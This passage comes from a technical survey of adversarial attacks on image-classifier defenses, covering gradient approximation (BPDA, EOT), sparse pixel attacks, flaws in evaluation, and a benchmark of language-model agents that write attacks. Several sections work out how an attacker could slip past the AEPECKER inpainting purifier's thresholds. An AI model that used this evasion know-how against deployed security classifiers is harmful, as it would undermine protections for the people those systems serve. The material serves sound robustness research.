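G(v) = 0.5 + s(v)·(v − 0.5), with s(v) = 1 / (1 + exp((|v − 0.5| − 0.3)/0.1))

The factor s falls smoothly from nearly 1 to nearly 0 around the threshold. At v = 0.9 the derivative of G is about −0.52, so the attacker now lowers the pixel. The attack settles near 0.76, where the real purifier does not change the pixel and the score is 1.51. A test of such a purifier that uses only the identity could fail for reasons unrelated to security.

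Athalye and colleagues suggest attacking purifiers with long chains of computation by searching over images that the purifier would leave unchanged. The attacker writes x = h(z), with h chosen so that T(h(z)) = h(z), and optimizes z, so the gradient never passes through the purifier's loop. BPDA can also avoid the loop when computing gradients. It reduced the accuracy of PixelDefend, which uses a generative model to move an image toward more probable ones, from a claimed 46% to 9% on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ limit of 0.031. Diffusion purifiers, which run a trained denoiser many times, pose the same difficulty, and errors in computing their gradients can make them look stronger than they are.

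BPDA was less successful against Defense-GAN, which replaces an MNIST digit with the closest image that a generator can produce. The attack succeeded only 45% of the time under an L2 limit. Athalye and colleagues could construct adversarial images that the generator can produce, which a perfect version of the defense would leave unchanged, but the actual search for the closest image was imperfect and changed them.

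### Averaging over random choices

Expectation over transformation, or EOT, deals with randomness by attacking the average output. Let t be one random version of the purifier. The attacker wants the gradient of the expected output, and can exchange the gradient and the expectation:

∇ₓ E[F(t(x))] = E[∇ₓ F(t(x))] ≈ (1/n) · Σᵢ ∇ₓ F(tᵢ(x))

Here t₁ to tₙ are independent draws, and F is the classifier's score or another objective the attacker chooses. At each step, the attacker runs the purifier n times, computes a gradient for each run, and averages the gradients. If the purifier also lacks a derivative, the attacker uses BPDA to approximate each gradient.

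EOT does not recover everything the purifier removes. Suppose a purifier replaces each altered pixel with its clean value with probability q, independently of the others, and that the classifier's score is linear. A perturbation that would have moved the score by d now moves it by (1 − q)·d on average. At q = 0.2 the attack keeps 80% of its expected effect, so the attacker needs a perturbation 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as strong, or 25% more. If every altered pixel is already at its extreme value and contributes equally, an attack that took 20 pixels without the purifier now takes 25. (This is generous to the defender, since a real purifier has to estimate the clean value.)

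An attack that reaches the threshold on average can still fail on a given run. At least 20 altered pixels survive in 62% of runs when the attacker changes 25, and in 97% when the attacker changes 30. An attacker who gets only one attempt, or whose image must keep fooling the system, therefore needs to alter more pixels than the average suggests.

When a defense is random, an attack's success rate depends on how successes are counted. Athalye and colleagues attacked a defense that randomly resizes and pads each image, and they counted a success only if the system gave the wrong answer ten times out of ten. Athalye and Carlini required nine out of ten when they broke pixel deflection. *Stochastic Security* (2020) recommends treating the expected output E[F(T(x))] as the defense, since it is a fixed function of the image even though the transformation T is random. Attackers typically estimate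 it from about 10 to 30 draws of T, which can be too few, so they may declare success on an image that the system would classify correctly on average.

Guo and colleagues proposed several input transformations in 2018, including one that drops random pixels and fills the gaps by total variation minimization, which favors smooth images. They attributed much of the protection to the hidden random choices. Athalye and colleagues combined EOT with BPDA and made the classifier output their chosen label for every ImageNet image they tried, using the smallest L2 budget Guo and colleagues had considered. An attacker can do this without knowing which pixels the purifier will drop, as long as they know how it selects them.

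Xie and colleagues defended a classifier by randomly resizing and padding each picture. Their strongest attack optimized against a small fixed set of resizing and padding patterns and left 32.8% accuracy. They called a larger attack "computationally impossible". The attack they ran was weak because it overfitted to the fixed set. Expectation over Transformation (EOT) draws fresh patterns at every step, and it reduced accuracy to 0% at an L∞ limit of 0.031.

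### Staying within the pixel budget

BPDA and EOT both yield a gradient for every pixel, but a sparse attacker may change only k pixels. In *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2019) adapted projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack for L∞ limits, to this k-pixel limit. Their version, PGD₀, takes a gradient step on the whole image and then replaces the result with the closest image that differs from the original in at most k pixels.

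This projection has an exact solution. For each pixel, let x be the clean value, y the value after the gradient step, and z the value y clipped to the range from 0 to 1. The gain from keeping the change is

(y − x)² − (y − z)²

summed over the three colors. The attacker keeps the k pixels with the largest gains at their clipped values and restores all the others. If y is already in range, the gain is just the squared size of the change. Clipping matters for bright and dark pixels. A step that moves a pixel from 0.9 to 1.5 looks large, but the pixel can only go to 1.0, so its gain is 0.36 − 0.25 = 0.11. Moving a pixel from 0.3 to 0.7 has a gain of 0.16 and takes priority.

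When a defense uses a purifier T, the attacker takes a step, restores all but k pixels, and then runs T and the classifier. This projection comes before purification because the budget applies to the submitted image, however many pixels differ after purification.

Keeping only the k largest changes at each step can lock the attack into the pixels it chose early. The changes to those pixels keep growing, while the projection resets all other pixels to their clean values. Zhong and Liu (2024) report in *Sparse-PGD* that PGD₀ often gets trapped this way. Other sparse attacks, such as SparseFool, do not strictly limit how many pixels they change, and they become much weaker when their results are projected onto a fixed pixel budget.

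Sparse-PGD writes the perturbation as p × m, multiplied pixel by pixel, where p contains the size of each change and m is a mask of zeros and ones that selects at most k pixels. The attacker updates p using the sign of its gradient, as in an L∞ attack. The mask is discrete, so the attacker keeps a continuous score for each pixel, updates the scores by gradient ascent, and sets the mask to 1 at the k highest-scoring pixels. Selecting the top k has no useful derivative, so the backward pass ignores the selection and uses the derivative of a smooth function of the scores. This is the same idea as BPDA, applied to the attacker's own limit of k pixels.

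The attacker also reduces the risk of getting stuck in two other ways. The first is to run two versions of the attack. One updates the size of the change only at the selected pixels, while the other updates it at every pixel so that a pixel entering the mask later already has a useful value. The second is to restart the mask. If the mask stays the same for three steps while the attack is still failing, the attacker draws new random scores.

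Sparse-PGD can also choose whole groups of pixels. The attacker fixes a pattern, such as a small square, and the mask marks where to place copies of it. An attack on a median filter needs this kind of search. If the purifier has no derivative, the attacker would use two substitutes on the backward pass, one for the choice of pixels and one for the purifier.

### Searching without gradients

An attacker can also avoid gradients altogether. *Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) uses random search, which needs only the system's output scores. The attack starts by picking k random pixels and randomly setting each one's red, green and blue values to 0 or 1. At every step it restores some of these pixels, alters the same number of new ones, and keeps the new image only if the correct class's lead over the highest-scoring other class has shrunk. It swaps fewer pixels as the search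 goes on. Every candidate has exactly k altered pixels, so the attack needs no projection.

The results are strong even on networks with no purifier. On ImageNet, with 50 of 50,176 pixels, Croce and colleagues measured the share of images that each attack caused two networks to misclassify. They allowed Sparse-RS up to 10,000 queries per image, and CornerSearch, an earlier attack by Croce and Hein, up to 600,000:

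| Attack | Access | VGG | ResNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| JSMA variant | white-box | 42.6% | 39.6% |
| PGD₀ | white-box | 87.0% | 81.2% |
| CornerSearch | black-box | 82.0% | 72.0% |
| Sparse-RS | black-box | 98.2% | 95.8% |

With 150 pixels, Sparse-RS fooled VGG on every image it had classified correctly, using a mean of 171 queries and a median of 25. On a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist L2 attacks, Sparse-RS had a success rate of 85.7% with 24 pixels, compared with 68.7% for PGD₀. Croce and colleagues attribute the weakness of gradient attacks to the discrete set of allowed changes, which continuous optimization handles poorly.

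Random search is well suited to a purifier with a hard mask because it uses only scores computed after purification, so T doesn't need a derivative. It can still stall where the score is flat. CornerSearch first tries every pixel at all eight corners of the color cube, then combines the highest-ranked changes. Behind a 3×3 median filter, the ranking would not distinguish between pixels in flat areas of the image. Sparse-RS changes all k pixels at once but scatters them at first, so it could also take a long time to get five into the same 3×3 window. Its patch version, which Croce and colleagues ran with 20×20 squares on ImageNet, is better suited to a median filter, but 400 pixels is a large budget and they tested it without a purifier.

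Randomness in the purifier also interferes with the search, because the attack keeps a candidate whenever its score improves, and that improvement may be due to chance. The attacker can submit each candidate several times and average the scores, but this multiplies the number of queries. A limit on queries can therefore give a random purifier some real protection against this kind of attack.

### When randomness helps the defender

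Researchers commonly assumed that attackers needed EOT to beat random purifiers. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues tested this in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* by rerunning published attacks without EOT. The original attack on Guo and colleagues' transformations used 1,000 steps with 30 draws each, or 30,000 gradient computations, and always succeeded. With one draw per step and a smaller step size, the attack needed only 1,000 computations and succeeded 99.0% of the time. For random resizing and padding, they cut the computations from 30,000 to 200, and the success rate was still 100%. On three other defenses, success rates without EOT were between 96.1% and 100%.

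An iterative attack samples the defense's randomness again at every step, so its steps average over that randomness without any special technique. Gao and colleagues tested this on a purifier that rotates each picture by a random angle of up to 90 degrees in either direction. Under an L∞ limit of 8/255, attacks using 10 steps with five samples each and 50 steps with one sample each both succeeded on every ImageNet picture.

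EOT did help when the purifier added a lot of noise. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.5 and 1,000 gradient computations, a targeted attack succeeded 40.3% of the time with ten draws per step and 34.8% with one. Both attacks still failed more than half the time, so defenders might consider adding more randomness.

Randomness also hurts accuracy on ordinary images, so defenders usually train the classifier F on purified images to give the same answer for every random draw. But if F(t(x)) = F(x) for every draw t and every image x, the purifier has no effect on the output and can't protect anything. This argument holds however the attacker's budget is measured.

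Gao and colleagues work through a case with a single input value. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and x is normally distributed around y with variance 1. The best classifier returns the sign of x. The purifier adds a random number with mean 1 and standard deviation σ, and the attacker can shift x by up to ε. With σ = 1 and ε = 0.5, their formulas give these figures:

| System | Clean accuracy | Correct answers that survive the attack | Correct under attack, of all inputs |
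| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No purifier | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |
| Purifier, original classifier | 71.1% | 85.7% | 60.9% |
| Purifier, retrained classifier | 76.0% | 83.9% | 63.8% |
| The same with a majority vote over many draws | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness as the share of originally correct answers that stay correct, shown in the middle column. The purifier raises it from 82.2% to 85.7%, but retraining removes about half of this gain, and the vote removes the rest. The defense does even worse in the last column, where the purifier never increases the share of all inputs that the system classifies correctly under attack. With the purifier, the system misclassifies more inputs even before an attack, and the answers that remain correct are on average harder to change. A paper that reports only attack success on correctly classified images could present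 this as an improvement.

Gao and colleagues found the same conflict on real pictures. They tested BaRT, a defense that applies a random sequence of image transformations and had withstood attack for three years until other researchers broke it in 2022. They applied up to six of its transformations to a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Fine-tuning the classifier on transformed pictures raised clean accuracy above 90% and the attack's success rate to nearly 100%. When the purifier was Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 or more, targeted attacks almost never worked before fine-tuning but worked much more often afterwards.

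Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) summarize this work in *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?* They say they found no evidence that random purifiers work in the white-box setting, except for randomized smoothing, which uses random noise to prove that no perturbation within a stated budget can change a prediction. They accept that randomness can hinder a black-box attacker with few queries, although a patient attacker may be able to infer the transformations and average over them offline.

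The conflict is less severe for a purifier that changes attacked images and leaves clean ones alone. The classifier then rarely receives clean images that the purifier has changed, so it doesn't need training to ignore those changes. Gao and colleagues identify this as one way to avoid the conflict, provided that the variance is confined to adversarial inputs. The approach suits sparse attacks better than most, because large isolated changes are easier to detect than small changes everywhere. But the purifier then has to recognize altered pixels, and an adaptive attacker will try to make them look ordinary.

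### Signs of a misleading test

Some results should make a reader doubt the attack more than they recommend the defense. Athalye and colleagues list these:

- A one-step attack does better than an iterative one.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where a gradient attack finds none.
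- A much larger budget doesn't raise the success rate.

The third and fifth are easy to check for a sparse attack. An attacker who can change every pixel can submit a photograph of something else, so a correct attack's success rate should approach 100%. If robust accuracy levels off well above zero as the number of changed pixels grows, the attack is probably broken.

Under a pixel budget, the second sign does not by itself show that a purifier hides gradients, because the black-box attack Sparse-RS beat white-box attacks even on networks with no purifier. A better check is to run both kinds of attack with and without the purifier. If adding the purifier lowers the white-box attack's success rate far more than the black-box attack's, the purifier is probably hiding gradients. Neither kind of attack is a reliable test alone, so Zhong and Liu combine Sparse-PGD with a black-box attack in a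 suite called Sparse-AutoAttack.

When an evaluation uses several attacks, Athalye and colleagues recommend taking the best attack for each image and then averaging. Suppose each of two attacks fools the system on half the images, and no image works for both. Reporting either attack alone gives a robust accuracy of 50%, although an attacker who tries both always succeeds. Athalye and colleagues also object to limits on the attacker's computing time. If two defenses fail against the same perturbations, the one that takes ten times as long to attack is not more robust.

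Passing all these checks doesn't establish security either. By 2020, nearly all new defenses came with some form of adaptive test, up from almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues examined 13 of them from leading conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one using existing techniques. The designers had often tested their defenses with an attack that broke an earlier one, without checking whether it suited the new one. One of the 13 used the Fourier transform to purify images of sparse changes, and it failed when the attack included the purifier.

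They advise attackers to start with plain gradient descent on the whole defense, including the purifier, and to add complications only when that fails. In a defense with many parts, one or two usually provide most of the protection, so the attack should target those. The attacker should also choose the objective carefully, because even a perfect optimizer can maximize a bad one without causing an error. Against detectors, they often searched for an image close to the original that the network represents internally like a real picture of another class. Sometimes it was better to use a black-box attack, without gradients, even with full access to the system.

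No single strategy would have broken all 13 defenses, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". Gao and colleagues add that an attacker should tune the standard methods before trying specialized ones. A successful simple attack reveals more about the defense's weakness than a complicated one that happens to work.

### Automating the attacker's work

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested the claim about automation on language models that write and run code. Each model received a defense's source code, 1,000 images and a perturbation limit, and had to produce adversarial versions of the images. The benchmark includes 51 implementations from published research and 24 from a self-study course, for which known defenses were rewritten to be easy to analyze. An attack succeeded if it reduced the defense's accuracy to less than half its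 accuracy on clean images. All the limits were L∞ (8/255 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, 0.3 for MNIST), so the benchmark doesn't measure attacks limited by the number of pixels they change.

General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defenses. Carlini and colleagues then built an agent that works through the task in stages and tested it with several models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it broke 11 of the 51 research defenses and 13 of the 24 exercises. With the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it broke 18 of the exercises but only six or nine of the research defenses (the paper gives both counts). Success on tidy exercises therefore poorly predicted success on real research code.

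The stages show where the agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet got stuck:

| Stage | Defenses completed, of 51 |
| --- | --- |
| Run the defense as a function from image to class scores | 31 |
| Make that function differentiable | 22 |
| Carry out a one-step gradient attack | 13 |
| Carry out an iterative attack | 11 |

The agent failed at the first stage on twenty defenses, often because their code altered the image in ways that were hard to convert. For the next nine, the usual obstacle was a component with no simple differentiable version. BPDA addresses this problem but needs a sensible substitute for the component, and the agent did not always find one. In one case it wrote a custom gradient that returned the sum of the input pixels, which was nonzero but useless for finding adversarial examples. When a defense had obfuscated gradients, the agent could take steps along them but never correctly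 identified a fix.

Other failures had little to do with security. No model broke any of the 16 defenses written in the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the models kept calling functions that version does not have. Giving a model the published attack on a defense did not significantly help. Attacking each defense cost between $0.51 and $3.74, depending on the model.

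These results qualify the claim of Tramèr and colleagues. An agent following a fixed sequence of stages broke about a fifth of the research defenses without human help, so some adaptive attacks can be automated. Models from early 2025 failed to break the rest, but later models may well do better. A failed automated attack is weak evidence that a purifier is robust, since the agent may have chosen a bad substitute or been unable to run the code. If an attack succeeds, it is easy to verify by running the defense on the images it produced and counting the errors.

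## Detecting and inpainting suspicious pixels

A median filter recalculates every pixel, although a sparse attack changes only a few. A purifier that could find the altered pixels could repair them and leave the rest alone. Fei Zuo, Qiang Zeng and colleagues built such a system, AEPECKER, in *Exploiting the Inherent Limitation of L0 Adversarial Examples*. They assume that an attacker who may change only a few pixels has to change each one by a lot, and that the altered pixels will mostly be isolated from one another. If so, a simple rule that flags extreme, isolated values should find them.

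### The mask and the repair

AEPECKER's purifier works on the red, green and blue values separately:

1. Rescale the image so that its smallest value is 0 and its largest is 1.
2. Flag every value below a threshold α.
3. Flag every value above a second threshold β, unless the pixel's other two values are both above γ = 0.7. This exception protects naturally bright areas such as sky.
4. Remove the flags from any connected region larger than a set size, because a few altered pixels are unlikely to form one.
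5. Replace the values that are still flagged by inpainting.

In an example from Zuo and colleagues, an attack changes a pixel from (0.32, 0.56, 0.62) to (0.33, 0.55, 0.96). With β = 0.8, the rule flags the blue value because it is above the threshold and the other two are below 0.7. The red and green values stay as they are.

Inpainting means reconstructing a missing part of a picture from what surrounds it. AEPECKER uses an algorithm by Alexandru Telea that starts at the edge of a gap and works inward. It estimates each missing value at position p from the known values at nearby positions q:

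I(p) = Σ w(p,q) · [I(q) + ∇I(q)·(p − q)] / Σ w(p,q)

The bracket takes the known value at q and extends the local slope of the image from q to p. The weights w favor positions close to p and in the direction from which the filling proceeds. The formula doesn't use the altered value, so once the rule has flagged a value, its size doesn't affect the repair. The repair gets worse as the gap grows, and the size limit in step 4 is based on Telea's recommended gap size of three to ten pixels.

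### Accuracy against attackers who ignore it

Zuo and colleagues tested the purifier on 1,000 successful Carlini-Wagner L0 images and 1,000 successful JSMA images from CIFAR-10. Both attacks were white-box but static, and they aimed for the next class in the list. They were run against different networks, with clean accuracies of 78.86% and 91.96%, so the columns below can't be used to compare the attacks. Each figure is the percentage of attacked images that the network classified correctly after purification.

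| Purifier | Carlini-Wagner L0 | JSMA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Rounding to 5 bits per color | 51.5 | 12.0 |
| Compression by singular value decomposition, best setting | 44.5 | 27.4 |
| Median filter | 79.8 | 85.3 |
| Inpainting, α = 0.1, β = 0.7 | 87.3 | 88.8 |
| Inpainting, α = 0.1, β = 0.8 | 86.2 | 91.2 |
| Inpainting, α = 0.0, β = 0.8 | 76.0 | 96.1 |
| Inpainting, α = 0.2, β = 0.8 | 86.5 | 77.3 |

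The headline results, 87.3% and 96.1%, come from different thresholds. Setting α to 0 turns off the test for dark values, because no pixel value is below 0. This gives the best result on JSMA but lowers the result on Carlini-Wagner images by ten points, presumably because that attack darkens some pixels.

This is because Zuo and colleagues set JSMA's step size to 1, the full range of a color value, so the attack raises each value it selects to the maximum. It never darkens a value, so testing for dark values can only do harm. The purifier may repaint dark areas that were never altered, or it may leave an altered value unrepaired because that value touches a dark area and is treated as part of a large region. At α = 0.2 and β = 0.8, accuracy on the JSMA images falls to 77.3%, below the median filter's accuracy.

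A defender doesn't know which attack to expect and has to pick one setting. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.8, inpainting still does about six points better than the median filter on both attacks. Even this margin is probably a little optimistic, because Zuo and colleagues compared the thresholds on the same images they used for the reported accuracies.

The rounding result is a reason to doubt that the Carlini-Wagner test was hard. Rounding to 5 bits restored 51.5% of the labels here but none in the tests by Xu and colleagues, who had tuned their attacks for high confidence. Many of the images in this test had probably only just crossed into the wrong class, so almost any disturbance would bring them back. The networks also differed, which may explain part of the gap. Inpainting restored 87.3% of the labels, far more than rounding, so it was doing something more specific than disturbing the image,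 but a more confident attack might have lowered that figure.

Inpainting lowers accuracy on clean images only slightly. Of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images that the ResNet had classified correctly, it classified 95.6% correctly after inpainting. Accuracy on JSMA images was nearly the same, at 96.1%, so at the best setting the purifier removed almost all of the attack's effect. Zuo and colleagues don't state which thresholds produced the clean-image result. If the drop to 77.3% at α = 0.2 came from repainting naturally dark areas, accuracy on clean images would fall at that setting too.

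On MNIST, with α = 0.1 and β = 0.8, accuracy was 88.2% on Carlini-Wagner L0 images and 86.1% on JSMA images, and accuracy on clean images fell by only 0.3 points. A defense based on the sparse Fourier transform reached 72.8% on the Carlini-Wagner images. It isn't clear how the published algorithm could produce the MNIST results. It keeps dark and bright flags in a single mask, so an isolated white dot on a digit's black background would merge with the flagged background into one huge region, which step 4 would exempt from repair. The actual code presumably treats dark and bright values separately.

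### The detector

AEPECKER also has a detector that decides whether to use the repaired image. It is a Siamese network, which means two copies of a small neural network with the same weights. One copy receives the original image and the other the repaired one. If D is the Euclidean distance between their outputs, training minimizes

(1 − Y) · ½D² + Y · ½ max(0, m − D)²

where Y is 0 for a clean image and 1 for an attacked one. Training thus pulls the two outputs together for clean images and pushes them at least a margin m apart for attacked ones. After training on both sparse attacks, the detector caught 98.4% of Carlini-Wagner L0 images and 99.5% of JSMA images on CIFAR-10, with false alarms on 2.0% of clean images. It also generalized from one attack to the other. A detector trained only on JSMA caught 99.4% of the Carlini-Wagner images.

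The quality of the repair has little effect on detection. When Zuo and colleagues replaced inpainting with rounding, which leaves most of the attack in place, detection rates were 99.4% and 99.6%, with 2.1% false alarms. They consider this a strength of the Siamese design. It also suggests that the network learned to recognize the speckle in the original image and relied little on comparing it with the repaired version.

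If the detector flags an image, the system classifies the inpainted version. Otherwise, it classifies the original. An image that fools the classifier both before and after inpainting therefore succeeds whether or not the detector flags it. The detector helps against such an image only if the system rejects flagged images instead of inpainting them.

### Seven successes in a hundred

Zuo and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew about the purifier. They ran the Carlini-Wagner L0 attack on 100 CIFAR-10 images. At each optimization step, they passed the intermediate image through the inpainting purifier and checked whether it still fooled the classifier. If none did, they restarted the optimization, up to ten times. The attack succeeded on seven images, changing fewer than 2% of the pixels. They contrasted this with the attack by He and colleagues, which succeeded 100% of the time against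 feature squeezing, and concluded that their own system was much more resilient.

The two attacks differ more than that comparison implies. He and colleagues included the median filter in the attack's objective, so every step moved toward an image that would survive filtering. In the AEPECKER test, the optimizer targeted the undefended classifier, and the purifier served only to check the results. The 7% success rate therefore measures how often an image happened to survive inpainting without being optimized to do so.

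The search also tried to change as few pixels as possible, whereas an attacker who has to get past inpainting would change extra pixels on images that need it. Zuo and colleagues didn't test larger pixel budgets. They say that attacks with a modified loss function might get past the detector, and they leave testing these to future work, along with other classifiers and larger images such as those in ImageNet. The steps they describe check only the classifier's output after inpainting, so the 7% result tests the purifier more than the Siamese network.

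### Values the rule does not flag

Zuo and colleagues checked their premise by tracking the attack on 100 images. As the optimizer reduced the number of altered pixels, the share of them with an extreme value rose to about 90% by the end. They then restarted the optimization whenever this share went above 80%, hoping to find a less extreme solution, but kept it below 80% in only 5% of cases.

This result shows how the standard attack behaves with no penalty or limit on extreme pixel values, so it is only weak evidence that an attacker needs them. The measure also counts every altered pixel that ends up extreme, even if it was already very dark or bright, and there is no comparable figure for unaltered pixels.

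The algorithm itself leaves an attacker several openings. What follows is an analysis of the published steps, not a report of experiments.

The simplest way to avoid detection is to stay between the thresholds. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.8, a color value of 0.45 can rise to 0.8 without being flagged, a change of 0.35 instead of the full 0.55. If the classifier's score rose in proportion to the change, an attack that needed 20 such pixels at full strength would need 32, so the thresholds would make the attack harder but not prevent it. A dark pixel loses proportionally less, since it can still rise by 0.7 or more.

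The rule lets white pixels through unchanged because its exception for bright areas covers any pixel whose three values all exceed 0.7, whether it is part of the sky or a white dot on a dark coat. At α = 0, the best setting against JSMA, black pixels also pass. Both colors may be useful to an attacker. In one study of breast cancer images that Morshed and colleagues review, the common colors in one-pixel attacks were yellow, white and black, and at α = 0 the rule would catch only the yellow pixels.

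Large groups of extreme pixels also avoid detection. If the size limit is ten pixels, a cluster of 11 is exempt, which is about 1% of a CIFAR-10 image. The solid 4×5 block that gets through a 3×3 median filter would also get through here, and it would keep its corners. The attacker may not even need a cluster, because an extreme pixel placed next to a large, naturally extreme area counts as part of that area and is also exempt. On MNIST, where the strokes are white and usually much larger than ten pixels, the attacker could thicken a stroke instead of adding dots to the background.

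Even the rescaling in step 1 can help an attacker on a low-contrast picture. Suppose the values in a clean image run from 0.1 to 0.6. An isolated blue value of 0.6 becomes 1.0 after rescaling, and the rule flags it. If the attacker also adds one pure white pixel, the range becomes 0.1 to 1.0, the blue value becomes 0.56, and the rule flags neither pixel. Adding a white pixel doesn't help if the picture already contains both black and white.

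Only an experiment can show whether these openings are enough for an attack on a real network. The direct test would limit altered values to the range the rule ignores and count how many more pixels the attack then needs. A brief search found no independent test of AEPECKER, but it was too narrow to rule one out. Some one-pixel attacks already give up some strength to make the change subtler. Morshed and colleagues mention one, OPA2D, that reduced the color distance by 20%, which suggests that attackers have at least some room to make their pixels less extreme.

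The closest experiments are on adversarial patches, where the attacker may change every pixel in a contiguous area, like a sticker on an object. *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (2020) examined Local Gradient Smoothing and Digital Watermarking, two defenses that look for suspicious regions and suppress them. White-box attacks that included the preprocessing broke both. *Saliuitl Ensemble Salience Guided Recovery of Adversarial Patches against CNNs* (Victorica, Dán and Sandberg, 2025) lists heavy reliance on fixed thresholds among the main shortcomings of existing repair methods, and uses a set of thresholds instead. These papers support the general worry about predictable masks, but they don't show how many scattered pixels an attacker would need against AEPECKER.

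### Why the identity substitute overshoots

A researcher who wants a stronger test might try BPDA with the identity as the substitute. As in the earlier hard-mask example, the attack would then push values past the threshold, where the purifier resets them.

If a purifier resets every pixel value above 0.8 to 0.5 and leaves the rest unchanged, and the attacker's score is twice the output, the best attack raises the value to exactly 0.8 and scores 1.6. An attack that substitutes the identity's gradient for the purifier's raises the value to 1.0, which the purifier resets to 0.5, so it scores only 1.0.

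Keeping the best image from the whole run, instead of the last one, fixes the problem for a single pixel but not for several. Suppose two pixels start at 0.2 and 0.7, each rises by 0.1 per step, and the score is twice the sum of the purifier's outputs. The second pixel crosses the threshold when the first is at 0.4. The best image in the run has the first pixel at 0.8 and the second at 1.0, which the purifier resets to 0.5, for a score of 2.6. With both pixels at 0.8, the score would be 3.2. In an attack on 20 pixels that all start at different values, there may be no step at which more than a few of them are near their best values.

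The smooth substitute described earlier would help, but when a rule's thresholds are known, it is easier to clip the altered values to 0.8 after every step. The purifier then does not change them, so its derivative with respect to them is exactly 1, as the identity approximation assumes. Against AEPECKER, the same clipping would keep altered values between α and β, adjusted for the rescaling. PGD₀ would need only a different clipping range. Sparse-RS, which sets colors to 0 or 1, could draw them from α and β instead, with white as an extra option.

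### Repairing a single pixel

Some researchers have designed repairs specifically for the one-pixel attack, where the attacker has far fewer options. A single pixel can't form a cluster, and the defense has to repair only one location.

The Patch Selection Denoiser, the 2019 method with the 98.6% success rate mentioned earlier, finds suspicious pixels by comparing the image with a denoised version instead of checking the pixels' absolute values. It denoises the image with a network trained on pictures with random black and white dots added. It then moves a small window across both versions and, wherever the number of strongly differing pixels exceeds a threshold, replaces that patch with the denoised one. The rest of the image stays unchanged, which avoids the general blurring that a denoiser usually causes.

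On CIFAR-10, the method defended against 98.0% of three-pixel attacks, 97.8% of five-pixel attacks and 98.9% of JSMA attacks. It does not automatically exempt white dots or mid-range values, since a white dot on a dark coat differs from its denoised version. But it has two thresholds, one for how much a pixel must differ and one for how many such pixels a patch must contain. An attacker who knows them can try to stay below either one. The reported rates may come from static attacks, which would not have tried to evade the thresholds.

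In *Do not get fooled*, Husnoo and Anwar (2021) proposed the image-recovery method mentioned earlier, which restored 98.7% accuracy. They designed it for neural networks in internet-connected devices. Morshed and colleagues report that the tests used LeNet on CIFAR-10 and MNIST. The method uses accelerated proximal gradient, a general technique for minimizing a function with a non-smooth penalty term. The defender has to tune the weight of that term, λ, by hand, and the best value was 0.5.

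For pictures with a few corrupted pixels, the usual way to apply this technique is to split the image x into two parts:

minimize ‖L‖* + λ‖S‖₁, subject to L + S = x

L is the repaired picture, and S holds the suspected corruption. The first term is the sum of the singular values of L, which is small when the rows of L are combinations of a few patterns (a low-rank image). The second term is the sum of the absolute values in S, which is small when S has few nonzero entries.

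If the method takes this form, it suits one-pixel attacks but would tend to miss solid blocks of changed pixels. An isolated change of size c increases the first term by at most c if it stays in L, but increases the second by only 0.5c if it moves to S, so the minimization tends to remove it. The same holds for twenty pixels scattered over different rows and columns, where the increases are at most 20c and 10c. But a solid 4×5 block is itself a simple pattern. It increases the first term by at most c·√20, or about 4.5c, compared with 10c for the second, so the minimization tends to leave it in the picture. At λ = 0.5 the two increases are equal for a 2×2 block, and any larger solid block would tend to survive. The 98.7% result would then be weak evidence that the method can stop an attacker who changes even ten pixels.

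Morshed and colleagues list another such repair, a three-stage reconstruction that locates changes by mapping differences and maintains 92% accuracy. They also describe an exhaustive search that detects more than 99% of one-pixel attacks on MNIST but requires a lot of computation.

### Erasing pixels at random

If a defense uses a fixed rule to choose which pixels to mask, an attacker can work out in advance which pixels will survive. Zuo and Zeng (2021), in *Exploiting the Sensitivity of L2 Adversarial Examples to Erase-and-Restore*, make this objection to another inpainting defense, whose mask depends on the areas the classifier relies on most. They instead choose the pixels at random. They designed their method to detect L2 attacks, which change most of the image slightly, and did not test it on sparse attacks.

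Inpainting defenses are based on the idea that the many small changes in an L2 attack only work together. Erasing some of them and filling the gaps from the surrounding pixels should break the attack but leave a clean picture looking much the same. Zuo and Zeng tested this on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. Erasing 5 to 15% of the pixels without filling them reduced clean accuracy from 100% to between 36% and 24%. With Telea inpainting, clean accuracy was 90.5 to 96.6%, and the success rate of Carlini-Wagner L2 attacks fell from 100% to between 3.1% and 7.1%.

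One detector makes 11 copies of an image, erases a different random 10% of the pixels in each, inpaints the erased pixels, and classifies the copies together with the original. A second, simpler classifier uses all 12 sets of class scores to predict whether the image is adversarial. On CIFAR-10, against a static attacker, one version detected every Carlini-Wagner L2 image and falsely flagged 0.6% of clean images. On ImageNet, it detected 98.9% of the adversarial images and falsely flagged 2.7% of clean ones.

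The adaptive test resembles the one for AEPECKER. The attacker knew the detector, checked every intermediate image against it, and restarted from a random state up to 150 times, which took about 450 seconds per image. The attack got past the detector on 21 of 500 CIFAR-10 images (4.2%). Seventeen of the 21 successes came in the first 50 restarts and only four in the next hundred, which Zuo and Zeng take as a sign that more effort would not help much. It may equally mean that restarting is a poor way to search for images that evade the detector, since the optimizer again had no information about it.

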